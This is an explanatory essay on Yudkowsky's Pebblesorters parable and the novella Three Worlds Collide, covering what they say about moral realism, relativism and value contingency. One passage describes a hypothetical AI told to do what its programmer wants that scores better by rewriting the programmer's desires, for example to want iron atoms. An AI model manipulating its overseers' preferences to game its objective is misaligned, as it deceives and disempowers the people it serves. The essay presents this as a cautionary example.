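# The Pebblesorters, the Babyeaters and the Superhappies as thought experiments about morality

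## The two stories and the question they were written to answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published two stories about morality on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared at the time with the economist Robin Hanson. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, posted on 10 August 2008, is a parable about the Pebblesorters, creatures who care above all about how many pebbles are in a heap. *Three Worlds Collide*, published in eight parts between 30 January and 6 February 2009, is a novella in which a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and regard this as the centre of morality. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves and want to abolish it everywhere else.

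Both stories belong to metaethics, the part of philosophy that deals with what moral words mean and what could make a moral claim true. It covers what sort of thing wrongness would have to be, while questions such as whether lying is wrong belong to ordinary ethics. Suppose there are minds as clever as human ones, who argue with each other, keep promises and go to war over principle, but whose deepest concerns have almost nothing to do with human concerns. They have a word that any translator would render as "right". The question behind the stories is roughly whether they and humans mean the same thing by that word. If they do, then at least one side is wrong about what is right, and it should be possible to say which. If they don't, it is hard to say what the human word refers to beyond the habits of one species.

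*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true and that nobody's opinion makes them true; a realist can say that a whole civilisation was mistaken about slavery. *Moral relativism* is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a culture's or a species', and that no standard outranks the others. A *terminal value* is something a creature wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. *Value contingency* is the claim that a species' terminal values depend on its history and could have come out differently. This claim doesn't imply relativism, because a realist can accept it and say that evolution might have produced some creatures who care about the wrong things.

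Yudkowsky says on the front page of the novella that he wrote it "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", meaning an account of morality that does not appeal to anything outside the natural world, such as a god or a special moral substance built into physics. His answer is that the aliens care about something other than morality and are not mistaken about it. Many readers drew other conclusions from the same plots, so the plots are worth knowing in some detail.

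### The Pebblesorters

The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree that making correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones is the most important thing in the world. Their philosophers hold that the only justified reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort pebbles. Yudkowsky only speculates about how they got this way. Runaway sexual selection may have begun by accident, or more powerful minds may have made them as a work of art and then abandoned them.

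A correct heap holds a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. The parable never uses the word "prime", and no Pebblesorter ever has the idea. They judge heaps by feel, which works well for small ones. The heaps of their early civilisation had counts like 23 and 29, both prime.

The Pebblesorters judge larger heaps less reliably. Three thousand years ago, a Great Leader named Biko built a heap of 91 pebbles and declared it correct, and his followers built many more. His mistake is understandable, because 91 is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't divisible by 3, but it equals 7 × 13. Over several centuries, as Biko's followers lost power, the most educated Pebblesorters came to sense that 91 was incorrect, and they eventually scattered every heap of that size. They had some regret, because a few of the heaps were great works of art, including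 Biko's original, which was made of 91 gemstones, each of a different type and colour.

Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of a much larger size, 1957 pebbles. The fighting stopped when a philosopher named At'gra'len'ley put a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19, since 1957 = 19 × 103. This was a hard case and an honest mistake, because someone checking by hand would try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 before finding that 19 divides 1957 exactly.

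At'gra'len'ley gave a proof. Anyone who knows the rule can set out 19 rows of 103 pebbles and see that 1957 fails it. The Pebblesorters don't know the rule. They see two heaps that everyone accepts as correct and, for reasons they can't put into words, take the sight as overwhelming evidence against a heap of 1957. The side that had been building heaps of that size reluctantly concedes that it had better stop, "at least for the time being". The argument is valid, though nobody on the planet knows why. The Pebblesorters' disputes therefore have answers, and their history contains real progress by the standard they are trying to meet, even though they have no theory of it.

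Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, hold that opinion about heaps has only wandered at random over time. Yudkowsky presents them as philosophers who like to shock people. They say each age condemns the ages unlike it and calls the result progress. Heaps of 91, for example, came into fashion and then went out. When their opponents reply "But… 13!", the Relativists answer that treating "13!" as a counterargument is just another convention. But 13 is a factor of 91 whatever the convention, and the Relativists are mistaken that opinion is a random walk. The arithmetic doesn't refute their larger claim, that nothing makes the Pebblesorters' standard better than another, because it can show which heaps are prime but not that anyone should care.

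In the last part of the parable, the Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving artificial intelligences. The Heap Relativists object that an AI would not belong to their species and might come to think that heaps of 8 are correct. They say it would be "no righter or wronger" than the Pebblesorters, but Pebblesorter civilisation is against heaps of 8, so nobody should build such a machine without strapping bombs to the computers and forcing it to make heaps of 7. Most Pebblesorters find the worry ridiculous. They think a mind with a brain the size of a planet would see at a glance that 8 was incorrect, and a mind that couldn't see it would be too stupid to be dangerous.

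They even run the case of Biko. Suppose he had built a machine with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the machine wants them, that told it to make as many heaps of 91 as possible. Surely, they reason, once the machine became clever enough it would notice the error and rewrite itself to prefer 101 or 103. (Both are prime. The Pebblesorters' examples are always good, even when their reasoning isn't.)

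The Pebblesorters' evidence is the whole record of life on their planet. Richer and better educated civilisations have settled disputes that divided their ancestors. The Pebpanzees, their nearest evolutionary relatives, make heaps of only 2 or 3, and occasionally a stupid heap of 9. Fish make no heaps. "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps," the parable concludes. "Why would that trend break?" But every heap-maker in the record is a Pebblesorter or a close cousin of one, so the record includes no very clever mind without an interest in heaps.

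Yudkowsky hid the pattern in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* well enough that at least two commenters say they missed it at first, one of them until another commenter mentioned prime numbers. A reader who misses the primes sees creatures fighting over nothing and may well side with the Heap Relativists, while a reader who notices them sees a fight over a question that has a definite answer but happens not to matter to anybody else. One commenter found it hard to believe that a species could invent computers without noticing prime numbers, and was told that a thought experiment doesn't have to be plausible.

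In January 2023 the group Rational Animations released a video that narrates the parable word for word. Yudkowsky returned to the device in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares on the dangers of AI, where birdlike aliens care about having a prime number of stones in their nests.

### The Babyeaters

Sorting pebbles hurts nobody except in the Pebblesorters' own wars, and no outsiders ever object to it. Yudkowsky changed both in the novella, where the alien practice is an atrocity by human standards and outsiders have the power to stop it.

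The story takes place in a future where AI never worked, biotechnology only half worked, and humanity nonetheless survived and found a way to travel faster than light. Ships travel along "starlines", wormholes that appear near stars. The layout of this network matters a good deal for the ending. No inhabited world is visible from any other by telescope, so a place with no starline to it is, for practical purposes, out of reach. A science vessel called the *Impossible Possible World* sets out from the colony system of Huygens, one jump from Earth, to investigate a disturbance. It arrives at the wreckage of a recent nova and finds an alien ship already there.

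The commander, Akon, decides to leave his defences down, as the aliens have. He is thinking of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He tells himself that any species that reached the stars must understand this. The aliens then send a short message and an enormous quantity of data, apparently a large part of their archives. The crew laughs when an automatic translator, with 70% confidence, renders part of the message as "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies".

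A day later in Yudkowsky's *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, nobody is laughing, because the crew has searched the archive for any interpretation in which the aliens don't eat their children and has found none. The adults are tall crystalline creatures, something like insects. The children have small bodies and full-sized brains, and they argue and scream as their parents catch and swallow them. A later part adds that they take days to die. "Preteens" would have been a closer translation than "babies", but the name has stuck.

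The ship's Xenopsychologist explains how this came about. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of offspring at a time, as many fish do. When they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees, they began to farm crystals and formed tribes that kept all the young together in pens. No tribe could grow enough crystal to feed every child. The more children a parent put into the pen, the more were likely to survive, so a parent who had fewer would have lost out. But the tribe as a whole did better if the adults killed many of the young early and saved the food for the rest. So the adults ate most of the children, and they punished any parent who hid a child or treated its own more leniently, much as human tribes punish traitors.

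That was the Babyeaters' first great social rule, and everything else in their morality grew out of it. As their societies became more complicated, evolution reused the emotions that enforced the winnowing for honour, friendship and loyalty to the group. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". The symbol for "wrong" is the same as the symbol for "mercy". (Biologists may have doubts about some of this, and readers did raise them.)

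Two details keep the Babyeaters from being ordinary monsters. They love their children, and they consider eating them holy because it means overcoming that love. They also no longer need to do it. Once they had the technology, they could have changed themselves so that each parent had a single child, but they chose not to because by then they saw the winnowing as the central truth of life rather than a way of coping with hunger. In the terms defined above, an instrumental value had become a terminal one.

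The Babyeaters gave up war between tribes after they adopted the scientific method, which gave them the idea that a large group of people might make a reasonable mistake based on poor data. In their last war, the science-users killed all the non-scientists. The Babyeaters write science fiction, and in nearly all of it the aliens eat their children too. In some stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species could evolve intelligence and cooperation any other way. The Babyeaters have thought a great deal about other minds, but they show the same confidence as the Pebblesorters and imagine nearly all of those minds as copies of their own.

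One officer asks whether the crew might persuade the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Ship's Confessor, a master of rational thinking who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to lead, says gently that he doesn't believe it works that way. The Xenopsychologist adds that succeeding might be worse than failing, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction if they became convinced that they had committed a wrong on that scale.

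The humans consider three options. They can exterminate the Babyeaters. They can save the children and then imprison them for life once they grow up and want to eat children of their own. Or they can leave and let the eating continue. They find all three unacceptable and are still arguing when another ship arrives.

### The Superhappies and what they offer

The newcomers' ship looks disgusting to human eyes and is far beyond human engineering. In their opening message, the crew say in all seriousness that they love humanity, want humanity to be super happy, and would like to have sex. The Superhappies have a single chemical system that serves as both DNA and nerve signals, so they exchange thoughts and memories along with genes when they mate, and sex was their first language. By love they mean the feeling that accompanies sex, which their translator can only label "untranslatable 2", and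 they are heartbroken to learn that humans lack it.

The Superhappies also have the Babyeaters' archive, and it affects them more than it affected the humans. They feel whatever they understand others to be feeling, and most of the crew collapses from the children's pain. A new commander takes over and introduces herself as the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu. A "kiritsugu" belongs to a line that can set feeling aside in an emergency. She asks Akon why he hasn't disabled the Babyeater ship, and he answers that the Babyeaters did not disable his.

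Then she turns to humanity. When her species acquired the technology, it removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. It has no crime, war or lying. Humans could have done the same but didn't. The Superhappies share the pain of others, so human existence now hurts them, and she asks whether humanity will put this right.

Akon argues that the Superhappies suffer when others suffer and would surely think less of themselves if they didn't, so they must agree that pain is sometimes worth having. Their representative replies that their sympathy is a general faculty for feeling what others feel. They never made an exception for pain because they didn't expect to meet anyone who still had any. If they ever met a species they could not repair, they would replace the sympathetic pain with an urge to help. Akon says that humans chose to keep their pain. She answers that this may be true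 of the adults, but human children have no philosophy of suffering, and when they hurt, they only call for the pain to stop. The humans had made the same point about the Babyeaters' children, who never consented to be eaten.

Before any decision, Akon and the Confessor talk alone. Akon asks whether humanity took a wrong turn long ago by not becoming like the Superhappies. The Confessor, who is some five hundred years old, has lived through a change in human values. When a younger generation legalised nonconsensual sex, his own generation was so appalled that it nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon, who grew up afterwards, has to try not to smile at this. Yudkowsky uses this exchange, the most disputed in the novella, to suggest that values depend on the century as well as the species, so that even Akon's own people would look monstrous to readers in 2009.

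In the fifth part, the Lady 3rd sets out terms that would combine the values of all three species until each is reasonably satisfied, and compensate everyone for every change they have to make.

| Species | What it must give up | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are sentient; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who still flee, scream and object, but who have no self-awareness until after the hunt |
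| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of whom they eat at almost the last stage before sentience; the Superhappies' "untranslatable 2" |
| Superhappies | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures, provided the total doesn't fall much | Extra infants, most of whom they eat, as humans would; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, though still no lying |

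The infant-eating is meant to compensate the Babyeaters. They lose the thing they care about most, and in return the other two species make themselves more admirable by Babyeater standards. Akon's first thought is that the whole proposal is unbelievably civilised. He points out to his officers that the Superhappies are offering humanity more than humanity had planned to offer the Babyeaters, since nobody on his ship had thought about compensation. The Lord Pilot says no, and the Xenopsychologist says very softly that she doesn't think refusing is an option.

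### Two endings

At this point the Ship's Engineer reports that one constant in the Babyeaters' physics differs from the value in human textbooks by ten orders of magnitude. A test with the ship's drive showed that the Babyeaters' value is correct. Human physicists had evidently found the true value long ago and covered it up, because it means that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can turn a star into a supernova. The explosion also destroys the star's starlines.

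The crew realizes that blowing up the main star of the nova system would keep the Superhappies from ever reaching humanity. It would also kill everyone aboard, which they are ready to accept. Then Akon reminds them of the Babyeater children. Without that system, nobody could reach the Babyeaters either, and they would go on eating their children forever. He decides that humanity can't secure its freedom by leaving the children to that fate, and he tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept the Superhappies' offer.

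She asks whether the humans are allied with the Babyeater ship. He says no, without thinking, and the Superhappies destroy it. She explains that negotiations with the Babyeaters failed, as her people had predicted, and that they will now impose the changes by force. They expect this to take a few weeks, after which they will come for humanity. As the ship prepares to go home, the Lord Pilot lunges at Akon. Behind them the Confessor draws a stunner, which he may use only on someone who has lost his mind, and the instalment ends as his arm sweeps out.

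Yudkowsky originally wrote one ending, in which the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. He then thought of a second ending, wrote it too, and made the choice between them a test for readers. Below the fifth part, he stated the first option and left the second blank. If a commenter proposed the missing move before he posted the next instalment the following day, it would become the True Ending, the one that really happened in the world of the story. Otherwise, the True Ending would be the first one, the surrender. Readers would see both endings either way. The format comes from visual novels, a kind of interactive fiction in which one plot often has two endings.

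Commenters in the thread proposed blackmailing the Superhappies with the threat of a supernova, warning the Babyeaters, or blowing up the Earth's own sun, and some suspected that a third party controlled both alien species. Others worked out the solution from how the star systems connect. Humanity is connected to the nova system only through Huygens. If the ship goes back to Huygens and destroys its star, the Superhappies lose their route to humanity but keep their route to the Babyeaters, so they can still rescue the children. For that to happen, the Confessor has to stun Akon, who has given his word and would keep it.

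The Normal Ending, "Last Tears", appeared on 4 February 2009. *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a post from a later series that revisited Yudkowsky's essays in order, summarizes it as "Humanity accepts the Superhappies' bargain." Under the terms above, the Babyeaters' children stop dying in pain, nobody at Huygens is harmed, and humans no longer feel pain or embarrassment, but they eat infants.

The True Ending, "Sacrificial Fire", followed a day later. The Confessor stuns Akon and takes command. He concedes that Akon was sane, and so he has betrayed his calling. Back at Huygens, the crew raises the alarm as fast as possible through the colony's prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. They offer a contract stating that the starline to Earth will close in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone still in the system will die within half an hour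 of that. About fifteen billion people live on the planet. The President of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse calls the ship to demand an explanation. She says that there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the children, but that with eight hours they could call in ships from Earth and save everyone. She threatens to destroy the *Impossible* unless the crew promises her nine hours, and her own Confessor stuns her. The crew sets off the star on schedule, and the Lord Pilot ends the ship's final report by shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

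The eighth part is an epilogue set in the nine minutes before the blast reaches the ship. The officers bicker, make bad jokes and wait to feel something about the people they have just killed. The Engineer, who came from Huygens, feels it first. The Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's instruments, suggests that he have the Confessor stun him so that he won't suffer. He refuses, because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right".

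## The author's reading: aliens are not mistaken about morality, they care about something else

Yudkowsky published the parable in the summer of 2008, in the middle of a long series of posts on metaethics that give his own account of the Pebblesorters. He thinks they are doing something other than morality, which fills the same place in their lives, rather than doing morality badly. On this *fixed-reference reading*, "right" refers to one fixed standard, the one that human moral judgement tracks, and an alien word that plays the same role refers to a different standard.

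### What a Pebblesorter can be wrong about

"Correct" in Pebblesorter speech refers to primality, although no Pebblesorter could say so. *The Meaning of Right*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky in the same series, gives an example of how a species could fail to know what its most important word refers to. It describes a mind that automatically tags every group of objects with its remainder after division by 5. A group of 17 would seem the same to this mind as a group of 2, since 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. The mind might not know how to divide or even count, and might only have five words for five ways that groups can look. But calling a pile "remainder-2-ish" would still be a definite claim, and anyone who could count could check it.

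The example also helps with a worry about where such a property is. Remainder-2-ishness is the result of a calculation about the pile, and the calculation has one answer. It isn't a physical ingredient of the pile like electric charge. Yudkowsky thinks "correct" and "right" both work this way.

That is why all the Pebblesorters can be wrong together, as they were about Biko's heaps of 91. In *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a 2012 discussion of the parable, one reader suggested that random heap sizes would have worked better because the pattern distracts readers. Another answered that the pattern was the point, because some computation determines which heaps are correct even though the Pebblesorters can't state it, just as humans can't state the one that determines right and wrong.

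The answer seems right. If the correct sizes were just a list, At'gra'len'ley could only have reported a different feeling about 1957. Because the sizes follow a pattern, At'gra'len'ley could use heaps of 19 and 103 to show the other side a reason it had missed. A third reader noted that multiplying 19 by 103 is much easier than finding those two factors, which explains how a whole country could miss the factors and then accept them once someone pointed them out.

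### What the human word refers to

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky starts from how people justify actions. In his example, someone should press a button because it pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops a train that is about to hit a child. Each "should" depends on the next one, and the last is that the child should live, for which most people have no further justification. For a simple machine that plans only how to save that child, "should" could stand for "leads to the child living".

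For Yudkowsky, human morality is a very large standard that nobody can write out. He sketches it with questions, such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The standard also includes the moral arguments that would change people's minds if they heard them, so a person's present values only approximate it. This is how he explains moral progress. People who enslaved their defeated enemies were wrong by the same standard that their descendants use, much as Biko's followers were wrong about heaps of 91 pebbles.

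The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this leaves no room for error. Suppose Bob thinks abortion is wrong, and when he says "right" he is referring to Bob's morality. Then surely Bob's morality prohibits abortion, and there is nothing to dispute. Yudkowsky replied on the day he posted the parable that Bob doesn't automatically know what his own morality implies. He compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that has only six internal states but writes more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops. Someone could know the machine's whole design and have no idea what it would write.

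Bob might be wrong about whether a fetus is aware of anything, or confused about consciousness. He might also have given up Christianity and consider its influence on his judgement invalid, but still be swayed by it without noticing. In that case his verdict doesn't follow from the values he endorses.

One person can be wrong about morality, but Bob and Sally can disagree about it only if they are talking about the same thing. Yudkowsky thinks humans nearly always are. Even a psychopath shares the common standard if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people. Yudkowsky considers it extreme to tell another human that there is nothing to argue about, and thinks people should reserve that claim for cases like a machine that wants only paperclips.

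The parable can't support this step, because Yudkowsky stipulated that all Pebblesorters care about primes. One commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* thought that humans have nothing equivalent, and that some of their moral disputes would survive any amount of information. Another pointed out that some people regard a pig as a machine for turning corn into meat while others regard it as the moral equal of a human, and saw no way for either side to convince the other, even in principle. Yudkowsky is betting that few moral disputes are like this. If many are, "right" names somewhat different standards for different people, and the fixed-reference reading would have to apply to groups smaller than the species.

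*Morality as Fixed Computation*, which Yudkowsky posted two days before the parable, explains why he thinks the standard should be *fixed*. In it he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's summary of his position, which was that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. He asks the reader to imagine pressing 2, + and 3 on two calculators. The ordinary one works out 2 + 3 and shows 5. The other works out what it is itself about to show, so any answer it shows is correct, whether 5 or 12.

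Yudkowsky thinks Ord's formula makes people too much like the odd calculator, since it would make anything right if they ended up wanting it. When people wonder what they should do, they are asking something more like how to keep their friends from getting hurt, not trying to predict their own decision.

He came to this by thinking about an AI with the instruction to do what its programmer wants. Suppose the AI gives 20 points for 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 points for 30 units of something the programmer wants strongly. It can then score better by changing the programmer's desires than by satisfying the ones that are already there. It might make the programmer long for iron atoms, which are easy to make and very stable, and then produce a great many of them. The programmer would be delighted, but most people don't think that this would be a good outcome. (One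 commenter wouldn't have minded.)

### Two standards and no dispute

Suppose a Pebblesorter says that someone ought to scatter a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and a human says there is no reason to bother. Four days after the parable, Yudkowsky reworded claims like these so that they don't conflict, by putting "p-" in front of the Pebblesorters' moral words. One *p-should* scatter the heap, because 38 isn't prime and 19 is, but it is not the case that one *should*. Both statements are true, and well-informed humans and Pebblesorters would accept both. They could also agree that humans are better, because humans care about sentient lives, and that Pebblesorters are p-better, because Pebblesorters care about heaps.

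Yudkowsky then sides with the human perspective, "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". This follows from the earlier steps. A bystander should pull a child off the railway tracks because otherwise the child will die, not because the bystander is human. Human evolution explains why people respond to that reason, but it isn't part of the reason. The remark can still sound like a trick, since a Pebblesorter could make the same speech with "p-" in the appropriate places, as commenters soon pointed out. Many of them concluded that Yudkowsky was a relativist, which he denies.

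Yudkowsky made the point more aggressively on 16 August in *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree about whether the rabbit should be out grazing or inside the fox. Yudkowsky answered that hot air rises while people fall, and nobody wonders what moral justification the air has. In his view, neither the fox nor the rabbit has any opinion about what should happen. He had already treated natural selection the same way. It leaves a dying gazelle in pain long after the pain has stopped being useful, but it does so without reaching any conclusion about cruelty.

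Yudkowsky put the Pebblesorters in the same class as hot air and foxes. He said that they "just sort pebbles into prime-numbered heaps", and not because they think everyone should. This goes too far, because the Pebblesorters, unlike hot air and foxes, have philosophers and have given up a kind of heap after centuries of argument. Tyler replied that the example needs creatures we do regard as moral agents, such as two alien races. The case that Pebblesorters and humans don't disagree has to rest on what the Pebblesorters' arguments are about, so comparing them to foxes, which don't argue, doesn't support it.

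The analogy shows that agents can be in conflict without disagreeing. Game theorists routinely describe agents with opposed goals without supposing that either has made a mistake. Humans and Pebblesorters might go to war over a rocky planet in the same way, with neither side mistaken.

Roko, another regular commenter, proposed a test that seems to favor neither side, because it doesn't start from human tastes. He wanted to find the goals that most possible agents would adopt as a means to whatever else they wanted, and then treat those goals as worth having for their own sake. Yudkowsky's less serious objection was that nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, so a person who followed the proposal would drive around without a destination.

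His more serious criticism of Roko used the Pebblesorters. When they see that 91 is 7 × 13, they too feel the force of a reason that holds at all times and places. It never occurs to them to ask why anyone should care about primes, just as it hadn't occurred to Roko to ask why anyone should care that a goal is universal. Most possible minds wouldn't care. Roko thought about it for a long time and then wrote that the criticism was largely correct. The argument doesn't prove that "right" has a fixed reference, but it makes it harder to reject the human standard merely because some minds would be unmoved by it, since that is true of every standard.

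### Three sentences and their truth values

The reading is easiest to test on particular sentences.

The claim "a heap of 91 is correct" is false. In the Pebblesorters' sense, a heap is "correct" only if its size is prime, and 91 = 7 × 13. The claim was false even when Biko made it and all his followers agreed with him. A human who doesn't care about heaps can see that it is false.

A commenter on the parable asked whether humans should send missionaries to teach the Pebblesorters that it is wrong to murder someone for building a heap of 15. The sentence "Killing a heretic over 15 pebbles is right" is false, even if the killer is a Pebblesorter and every Pebblesorter approves, because "right" is the human word and someone has died for the sake of a pile of stones. The heap is incorrect, since 15 = 3 × 5, but that doesn't settle whether the killing is right.

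Whether killing the heretic is p-right, to use the Pebblesorters' own word, is a separate question, roughly whether it leads to better heaps. The answer depends on what the heretic would have built later. One commenter thought that an AI with Pebblesorter values would generally prevent murder, because dead Pebblesorters can't sort pebbles. Whether or not the killing is p-right, it isn't right. That verdict rests on how clear the case is. Anyone can check the case of 91 by factoring, but no calculation can check this verdict, because nobody can write out the human standard.

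The claim "If humans had evolved to love killing, killing would be right" is false on the fixed-reference reading, though many people who accept that evolution shaped human values will feel some pull towards it. The speaker is an actual human, so "right" refers to what it refers to in actual human speech. Applying that standard to the imagined world means asking whether people there survive and control their own lives, and killing does as much damage to those things there as it does here. The imagined killers would have a word that worked in their lives the way "right" works in ours, and they might be saying something true when they used it to praise killing, but they would be talking about a different standard. Similarly, if the Pebblesorters had evolved to love heaps of 8, the number 8 would still be 2 × 2 × 2, and so not prime.

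A fixed standard can still take account of what people want, because happiness is one of the things it covers. Killing might therefore be less wrong in a world where the victims were eager to die. Tom McCabe raised a similar case in a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He imagined that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had reprogrammed everyone, including murder victims, to like murder, and asked whether an AI should follow people's old preferences or their new ones. Another commenter wanted the AI to change everyone back and would not take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. Someone replied that a person born in 1800 could have used the same excuse to ignore the arguments against slavery.

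Yudkowsky answers this in his post. He allows that moral arguments can change even a person's terminal values, and what the person counts as a moral argument, provided that these changes develop from the original starting point. People came to oppose slavery partly because of arguments they could follow, whereas the Dark Lords rewrote their victims. Ord asked in the same thread about cases between these extremes. If somebody's preferences change later in life, did they mean something different by "should" before the change, or were they wrong either before or after it?

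The legalisation of nonconsensual sex in the novella is a hard case of this kind. The Confessor's generation abhorred it, and Akon's takes it for granted. The Confessor's contemporaries were mistaken if hearing all the arguments would have changed their minds, but if the change was mere drift, Akon's people have lost track of the standard. The novella doesn't establish which is the case.

### "Pebblesorter::should"

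The best-known exchange about the parable's vocabulary also involves a heretic. A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* told a story about a Pebblesorter who teaches that all heaps are transient and that the path to enlightenment is to build none. The other Pebblesorters kill him. Yudkowsky replied, "As well they Pebblesorter::should have!"

The double colon comes from the programming language C++. Large programs often use the same name for different things, so programmers sort names into *namespaces* and write the namespace before the colons. A function called "should" in the Pebblesorter namespace can do something different from a function called "should" in another namespace. Yudkowsky therefore meant that the killing met the Pebblesorters' standard, not that they should have done it.

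The commenter TheOtherDave was still startled, because he had thought Yudkowsky didn't approve of using "should" this way. Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky used to recommend "would-want" for what aliens are after, so that "should" would have only one meaning. Yudkowsky apologised and said that he usually does avoid this usage, but hadn't seen how else to make the joke, since the idiom is "as well they should". He added that in C++ a name inside one namespace has nothing to do with the same name in another.

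Someone else tried to explain the notation with an invented function, "murdermax", which scores possible histories by how many people are murdered in them. One can say that people murdermax::should be murdered without recommending murder. The explanation is good, but it was based on a misreading of TheOtherDave, who already understood the notation and only wondered why Yudkowsky was using it.

A more critical commenter wrote that if the two functions had nothing to do with each other, nobody would have thought to give them the same name. That seems fair, at least about the Pebblesorters. Nobody would call murdermax a kind of "should" without being prompted, because it is only a scoring rule, whereas the Pebblesorters use their word to give reasons and admit mistakes, and they organise their lives around it. Yudkowsky can grant all of this, because he holds that what a word refers to depends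 on the standard it tracks, and two words can play the same role while tracking different standards. Philosophers have challenged him most on whether the shared role is enough for a real disagreement.

### Arguing with a Babyeater

Characters in the novella express the same view. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", so the puzzling line in the aliens' first message was probably a compliment, meaning that the humans must be good because they hadn't attacked. A tactful translator would have written "good", but on the fixed-reference reading the literal translation is more accurate, because the word is about eating children. The Xenopsychologist in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* even suspects that the Babyeaters meant the line literally, and had inferred from the humans' restraint that humans eat their young.

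The Confessor doubts that anyone could argue the Babyeaters out of their practice. This fits the author's view, because it is hard to think of an argument the crew could have used. The Babyeaters know that the children suffer, because the children scream at them, and they already love the children. An appeal to mercy is unlikely to persuade creatures who write "mercy" and "wrong" with the same symbol.

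The Babyeaters have some false beliefs. Some of their fiction treats baby-eating as the only route to intelligence and cooperation, and humans are a counterexample. The crew could easily correct this mistake about evolution, but the Babyeaters would go on eating their children. The Pebblesorters' war over 1957 ended because one side had made a mistake by its own standard, and the crew has found no such mistake in the Babyeaters' central practice.

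This reading also better explains the Xenopsychologist's warning that the Babyeaters would exterminate themselves if the humans persuaded them. Persuading them would mean giving them the human view of eating children, not correcting an error in their own reasoning. They would then feel human guilt, but they would still have their rule that wrongdoers must die and no idea of forgiveness.

On this reading, the officers can believe that the Babyeaters have made no moral mistake and still consider stopping them by force. Human judgement tracks the moral standard, but the standard isn't only about humans, so a child's pain counts whatever the child's species. The same standard supports milder treatment of the Pebblesorters. One commenter thought it would be wrong to destroy or reprogram them, and when they are at peace it is hard to see what would justify doing so.

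The Babyeaters are a more awkward case for Yudkowsky than the Pebblesorters. They have honour, friendship and loyalty, and they love their children, which makes it harder to believe that they, like the prime-obsessed Pebblesorters, aren't talking about morality at all. In August 2008 Yudkowsky allowed that some alien species, perhaps even most of those that evolved, might do some right things, because compassion grew out of pressures that other species could face too. A Babyeater who keeps a promise to a friend may therefore be doing something right as well as something good by Babyeater standards.

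## The relativist reading: no species' values are privileged

Many readers concluded from *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* that human morality is as arbitrary as sorting pebbles. The plot encourages this reading because the Heap Relativists, though wrong about 91, are the only Pebblesorters who warn that a powerful AI might not care about correct heaps. One commenter on the parable wrote, "This seems to imply that the relativists are right."

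Psychologists have found another likely reason. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues report six studies of how people judge moral disagreements. Participants tended to think that one side had to be wrong when both sides came from their own culture, but they became more relativist as one side's culture or way of life grew more foreign. The most foreign people in the studies were extraterrestrials called Pentars, whose psychology was very different from ours, and Pebblesorters are at least as foreign as that.

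In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021) think that people are still objectivists about harmful acts that seem unjust, and side with whoever calls such an act wrong. If so, it matters that the Pebblesorters parable is about pebbles, because a heap of 8 does nobody an injustice, whereas the Babyeaters have victims who scream. These studies can explain why people easily arrive at a relativist reading, but they can't show that it is correct.

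### Yvain's two claims

The clearest version of the relativist reading came from Yvain, a pseudonym of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He concluded from the parable that judgements made within a moral system aren't arbitrary, just as it isn't arbitrary to say that a number is prime. But he wrote of the system itself, "Which moral system the human race uses is relative, arbitrary, and meaningless". The Pebblesorters have no reason to prefer prime numbers to even numbers or perfect numbers (such as 6, which is the sum of its smaller divisors, 1, 2 and 3).

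One commenter objected that people mostly call an act immoral when they expect it to harm others, which is hardly arbitrary. Another answered that this applies only to judgements within the system. That seems right. Human morality is largely about harm, as Pebblesorter morality is about primes, but that doesn't give an outsider any reason to adopt either. A further reply said that the preference for avoiding harm isn't written into the universe, and that an AI without it couldn't prove that it ought to have it. The writer of that reply still preferred a utopia of freedom to being turned into paperclips, and saw nothing wrong with that preference.

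Relativists of this kind can still care about things, because people can mind being made into paperclips without believing that it is objectively bad. A gloomier commenter mistakenly concluded that if nothing matters objectively, then nothing matters, "not even being made into paperclips". The Heap Relativists avoid this mistake, since they think no heap is really incorrect but still want bombs strapped to the computers.

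Yvain also thought the Pebblesorters would do best with something like *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out and do what its makers would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

### A Pebblesorter who argues like Yudkowsky

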